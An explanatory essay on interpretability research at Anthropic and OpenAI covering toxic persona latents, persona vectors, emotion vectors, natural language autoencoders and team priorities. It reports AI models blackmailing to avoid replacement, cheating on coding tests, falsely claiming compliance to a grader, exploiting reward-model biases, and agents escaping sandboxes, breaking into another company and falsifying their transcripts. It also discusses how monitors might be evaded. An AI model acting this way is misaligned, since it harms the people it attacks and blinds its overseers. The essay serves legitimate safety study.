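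Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned many characters during pre-training, some of them nasty. In their view, training the model on bad advice strengthens a nasty character, because that character makes bad advice more likely, and the model then takes on the character's other behaviour too.

These models had copied written examples, which could have conveyed a lot about the character behind them, so the team also used reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes its own answers and gets back only a score. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, the reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned well beyond the subject of its training, especially in a version without safety training. A score carries too little information to describe a villain, so this is good evidence that the model could already represent one. In its chain of thought, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy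 persona" or to AntiGPT, a character from a well-known jailbreak.

### A warning sign and a repair

The toxic persona latent might help developers detect misalignment early. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

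The latent also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had already used nine of those models to rank the latents. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests offers a more independent check. It scored 0% for misalignment, yet the latent was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. The cheating model had become more deceptive. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering with the toxic persona latent did not increase that kind of deception, but steering with a separate "deception" latent did, so the toxic persona latent's activity signaled a problem without identifying its type.

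The team easily repaired the model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, misalignment fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. This kind of repair doesn't require interpretability, but developers do need to know that something is wrong with the model.

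In December 2025, OpenAI looked at the other end of the ranking, the latents whose activation had fallen most. According to *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, many of those that could repair the model involved explaining, answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell furthest activates on instructional writing and, in chats, most strongly at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Steering the misaligned models with this latent brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. All the other repairing latents made the answers less coherent.

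Turning these latents down in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it malicious. OpenAI concludes that the toxic latents drive misalignment while the helpful ones protect against it. By this explanation, bad training strengthens a toxic character and also weakens a helpful one.

### Anthropic starts from a named trait

The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with a trait and a written description of it. The main examples were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme led the work, with outside partners.

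An automated pipeline writes contrasting prompts, some that encourage the trait and some that discourage it. The model answers questions under both kinds, and a second model scores the answers for the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

No SAE is necessary. As a check, the researchers steered with the vectors, and the "evil" one made the model talk about unethical acts.

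To study changes in character, OpenAI used GPT-4o, whereas Anthropic used two open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In their circuit tracing work, Anthropic had studied a commercial model and OpenAI had studied tiny ones. Anyone can repeat Anthropic's experiments on character, but they don't show that the same corrections would work on Claude. OpenAI's results are about a model that people used, but outsiders cannot examine its activations.

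The simplest use of a persona vector is to monitor how far a model's activations point along it during a conversation or over training. In Anthropic's tests, the "evil" vector was active before the model began an evil answer, so its activation predicted the behavior. However, the test prompts encouraged or discouraged the trait to varying degrees, which probably makes the shift easier to detect than an unintended one.

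The vectors can also correct a model after bad training. The team made datasets that gave models unwanted traits. One dataset, of wrong answers to maths problems, made models evil and sycophantic as well as unreliable. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reduced these traits but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The third use, preventative steering, does the opposite by adding the "evil" vector while the model trains on the bad data. Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift of 3 units towards evil. Normally, training changes the weights until the model produces that shift by itself. If the researchers supply the 3 units, fitting the data requires much less change to the weights in that direction. The researchers stop adding the vector when training ends, and the model keeps most of its old character. In Anthropic's experiments, this limited the unwanted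 traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

Finally, a persona vector can flag bad data before anyone trains on it. For each prompt $x$, the researchers compare the answer in the dataset, $y$, with the answer the model would have given anyway, $y'$:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The researchers call this measure the "projection difference" in their forum summary of *Persona vectors*. It estimates how far the data would push the model towards the trait, and it predicted well which datasets would cause which traits. The team also tried it on a million real conversations with chatbots. Training on the examples with the highest scores for sycophancy produced more sycophancy than training on random ones, even after a language model removed the openly sycophantic examples. Some of the flagged examples looked harmless, such as requests for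 romantic role-play. Screening data this way is the most useful of the four applications, because it can catch data that reading would miss and it doesn't change the model itself.

### What would each method miss?

OpenAI's method can find things that nobody thought to look for, such as a connection between satire and the effects of bad medical advice. However, the team used questions that it already knew would bring out the misbehaviour. When it ranked latents using only the training data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. Somebody would have to pick them out of that list, and it is unclear how to confirm which latents matter without a test for the behaviour. The method also misses any change for which the SAE has no latent. Wang and colleagues add that longer training could alter the activations too much for a standard SAE to remain useful.

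A persona vector measures a trait directly, without an SAE dictionary, but only if somebody has named the trait. A company that monitors evil, sycophancy and hallucination could miss a growing tendency toward sabotage. The model must also be able to display the trait on request, because the vector comes from examples of it. One vector may also combine several concepts. According to *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by Anthropic researchers, the "evil" vector breaks down into SAE latents for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A developer could use OpenAI's method to find what has changed, then build a persona vector to monitor it.

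In May 2025, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme had started on a method much like OpenAI's, but they stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes how they trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same Llama and Qwen models. After the models were trained on bad medical advice, latents for evil personas, manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains became more active. Switching off ten of these latents in one layer of each model greatly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

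The ten latents in Llama also became more active after training on *good* medical advice, though less so, which means some of the increase came from training in general rather than from anything bad in the data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts OpenAI's comparison to cancel out changes caused only by training on a particular subject. The researchers still chose the final latents by hand from written descriptions, favouring ones that mentioned jailbreaks, deception or mockery. This makes it easy to overlook latents whose descriptions don't sound malicious.

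### Does training select a character?

Anthropic's researchers have turned the explanation that Wang and colleagues proposed into a general theory. On the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters. Post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant, then works like evidence about which of those characters the assistant is:

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

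Suppose a model starts with 99% of its weight on an honest helper and 1% on a saboteur. The helper would leave a security hole in 1% of programs and the saboteur in 50%. One insecure answer raises the saboteur's share to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. Real training is far more gradual, but the example shows how narrow evidence could change a whole character. It also explains the experiment in which users asked for insecure code, since both characters would write it and their shares would not change.

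The theory also accounts for odder cases. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can make it answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names might well have said the same, even though the number has nothing to do with birds.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the assistant with other characters a model can play. The researchers, who included Anthropic staff and Fellows, had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and found that the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the models' normal assistant. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average activation across the roles.

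Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away when simulated users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum, $\tau$, for the activation $h$ along the axis $v$ (scaled to length 1):

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum is 5 and the activation along the axis is 3, the formula adds 2. If the activation is 7, the formula changes nothing. In two of the models, this method cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

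A version of the axis exists before post-training, which supports the theory. When the team steered models that had only been pre-trained towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. But the axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, not how harmful it is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far away, yet only the demon role led to many more harmful answers.

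Anthropic has also studied character in one of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. As a user's stated dose of a painkiller rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

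The vectors do affect the model's behavior, though. In one test, the model learns that it faces replacement and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time in scenarios like this. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. "Desperate" also made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. In those cases, a developer who relied on the chain of thought would have missed the cause, even though the chain of thought had been so revealing in o3-mini.

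Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that these vectors come from pre-training but that post-training changes when they activate. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased the activation of "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced that of "enthusiastic". This suggests that post-training reshapes the chosen character as well as selecting it. The same "desperate" vector activated when the model read the executive's pleading emails and when it planned the blackmail, which supports the idea that models use the same machinery for themselves as for other characters.

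Some of the evidence for selection is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's SAE learned its latents from pre-training text, so it could only describe changes in terms of what the model had learned by that stage. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge a similar bias, that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones. Other studies have found features that exist only after post-training, including some for refusing requests. In one study, these new features made up less than 1% of the total.

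One rival explanation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training "erodes safety alignment". This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after bad-advice training in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Betley and colleagues found the effect even in a purely pre-trained model.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* concludes that training on insecure code damages the model's ability to simulate characters, a more serious challenge to the idea that the training merely selects a toxic one. If that idea were right, the trained model should answer much like the original model playing a toxic character. Instead, its answers bunched near the top of the rating scale and lacked the structure of the role-played answers. OpenAI's own results also suggest something more complicated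 than a switch to a single toxic character, since each bad dataset produced a different mix of misbehaviour and none matched the effect of any single latent.

Anthropic's researchers are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. In one of their tests, the assistant's preferences affected text it wrote as the user. The user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and one it disliked if the coin landed tails. When asked to continue that message, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The pre-trained version typically gave the two results nearly equal probabilities.

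Models clearly reuse much of what they learned about characters in pre-training, but it is still unclear whether later training mostly selects among those characters. The answer matters for monitoring. The same researchers imagine a model that has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to switch to Bob whenever they come up. The model as a whole would be deceiving its users, but neither character would be lying, so a persona vector for dishonesty might not detect the deception.

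## How do the two companies differ in staffing, spending and public emphasis?

Neither company publishes a headcount or a budget for interpretability, so author lists are the main clue to how many people work on it. Anthropic's lists are longer. Its 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet has 26 authors, and the study of Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues has 27. OpenAI's SAE paper has nine, and its paper on weight-sparse transformers has six. These counts only roughly indicate team size, since one company may list engineers whom the other would only thank, and people from other teams join individual projects.

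The closest thing to a public budget is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its new Superalignment group 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise covered all of the group's research on controlling very capable AI, including interpretability. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the group never received the 20%.

### Who stayed and who moved

Anthropic's interpretability research grew out of work at OpenAI that Chris Olah led before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has since kept one named team, which publishes in its own online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The series also includes small, unfinished results, and in the June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. That issue includes a new kind of SAE from the Fellows programme, so Anthropic was still developing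 SAEs a month after it published natural language autoencoders.

OpenAI's SAE paper came from the Superalignment group, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led. OpenAI dissolved the group after they left, shortly before the paper appeared. Leike, who said the group had sometimes struggled to get computing power, joined Anthropic. Some of the other researchers stayed at OpenAI. Leo Gao was first author of both the SAE paper and the one on sparse models, and Tom Dupré la Tour worked on the SAE paper and then on the toxic persona research.

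Two more senior people have almost certainly moved to Anthropic. Jeff Wu was the last author of OpenAI's SAE paper, and Dan Mossing of its 2025 papers on personas and sparse models. Both names appear on Anthropic's May 2026 paper about natural language autoencoders, which doesn't mention earlier employers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had already listed a Jeff Wu at Anthropic, with a note that the work predated the move. It is unlikely that two interpretability researchers are called Jeff Wu, and Mossing is a much rarer name.

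The last author listed on a machine learning paper is usually the senior one. If that holds here, OpenAI had lost the senior author on each of its three main interpretability papers to Anthropic within two years of the first paper. Their seniority made this a larger loss for a small team than the number of departures alone would indicate.

### What each company tells the public

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly for interpretability research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like an MRI scan for models, and worried that very powerful AI would arrive before researchers could build one. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, and urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into the field.

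OpenAI has been more measured. In November 2025 it published *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, an account of the sparse models for general readers, which compares mechanistic interpretability with reading a reasoning model's chain of thought. OpenAI said that reading the chain of thought was already useful but brittle, because models might stop writing down their reasoning in an informative way. It said that mechanistic interpretability had been less useful so far but could in principle explain a model more completely.

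That fairly describes both approaches at the time. It also meant OpenAI had a cheaper way to monitor its models and less immediate need for the expensive one.

Anthropic's research pages list 35 posts on interpretability, fewer than the 50 on alignment and the 38 from the team that stress-tests models for dangerous abilities.

### What each company released

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
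| SAEs | examples of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, but not the SAEs | code, SAEs for GPT-2 and a viewer for GPT-4's latents, but not GPT-4's SAE |
| Circuits | tracing tools for open models, but not Haiku's transcoder | sparse models and code |
| Natural language autoencoders | code and trained versions for open models, but not those for Claude | none |

Neither company releases anything that would require access to a commercial model's weights. Anyone can examine the sparse models that OpenAI's paper describes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did. Outsiders can try Anthropic's methods on other models, but they cannot check its results about Claude.

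### How natural language autoencoders work

Anthropic's newest major tool turns an activation into a paragraph of English. It needs two modified copies of the model under study, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

1. The researchers record an activation $h$ from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and insert $h$ where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
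3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads the description and nothing else. It outputs a guess, $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better guess:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The team therefore starts by training both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. After this stage the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60–80%.

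The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English, so the two copies could develop a private code, for example by encoding information in the order of the sentences. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing got worse during training, and the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat.

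The descriptions also have some causal connection to what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", using Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus with the difference between the two outputs. Opus then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

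Another recent Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, uses derivatives instead of a written description. A Jacobian gives how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly, so it can help estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later.

### Use in release audits

Anthropic has used these descriptions to check models before release. In one test of Opus 4.6, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this: a feature for "ends with 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the team concluded that Opus had registered the conflict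 but had not planned to lie.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview looks worse. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable stating that it hadn't. It gave no reason in its written output, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

The most important use may be detecting when a model represents a situation as a test without saying so, since a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them. For each transcript, the team described the activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in writing.

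These rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rates. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than Opus had openly expressed, because the randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the short passage where Opus expressed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test using a model whose odd behaviour had a known cause. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The model had learned of these biases from documents about an invented Oxford study. AI agents then tried to find the root cause of its behaviour using different sets of tools. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could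 find it without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

This is better evidence than a collection of striking examples, but it has weaknesses. When the agents could search only the pre-training data, which included the fake documents, search alone worked well and the new tool added nothing. The tool did help agents that could search all the training data, but those agents mostly searched data from later stages instead of the pre-training data that contained the documents. The result also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model revealed individual biases but not the reward model behind them. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. That seems reasonable, since the old rule undervalued such evidence, but it favors the tools that supply it.

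The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so using it on even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. Anthropic therefore can't run it on every token of a training run, though a linear probe might take little enough compute for that.

The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside blog post, therefore recommends independent checks before treating even a repeated theme as an audit finding. It also warns against rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions, because they could learn to satisfy the reader, and the developer would then have no way to tell whether the descriptions were accurate.

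### Use after something goes wrong

OpenAI has also applied interpretability to a commercial model, most notably in its research on GPT-4o's toxic persona. But its public account of its most serious incident relies on what the models wrote. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from the evaluator METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

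In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reports finding no use of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own 51 pages. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but the agents had looked into how to falsify those transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either.

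The word search suggests that the published conclusions don't depend on interpretability work, though it can't prove that nobody at OpenAI examined the model's internals. The lesson OpenAI drew was about chain-of-thought monitoring. It said that its current monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, OpenAI didn't need interpretability to stop this incident, but would need it for one in which the model's written reasoning showed no warning signs.

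In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into recent investigations of this kind, including cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### New priorities

In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey describes a substantial change in the team's priorities over the past year. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

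The main reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar change, with GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI had warned of this weakness in November 2025. It strengthens the case for looking inside models at OpenAI too, perhaps even more than at Anthropic, because OpenAI has relied more on reading what its models write.

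Anthropic's new priorities fit Amodei's goal for 2027 better than the old ones did, because reliably detecting problems is a narrower target than fully explaining the mechanism.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move almost exactly a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, and would measure its progress by experiment. Disappointing tests of SAEs contributed to that decision. Lindsey puts more emphasis on new demands from safety work, but the two teams now have very similar priorities.

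The best-known reply to DeepMind came from OpenAI's Leo Gao, in the December 2025 post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour and is more likely to carry over to future models. He cited the sparse models as progress. The argument about distinguishing explanations is strongest for deception, because an honest model and one waiting for an opportunity to deceive may act alike. But it supports Gao's programme only if the programme can work on models capable of such deception, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever reach the frontier.

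OpenAI has looked outside for expertise. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported talks with Goodfire, an interpretability company where Nick Cammarata works and in which Anthropic has invested. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The talks covered a possible partnership as well as a purchase, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's newsletter.

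The reported price shows that OpenAI's leaders considered paying a great deal for skills that several of its own researchers had taken elsewhere. OpenAI only explored the deal, so the price does not indicate how much it spends on interpretability.

OpenAI then named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire could provide the kind of evidence that Henry found missing from the July reports. Its independence is less clear-cut, because OpenAI recently considered buying it and OpenAI's closest rival is one of its investors.
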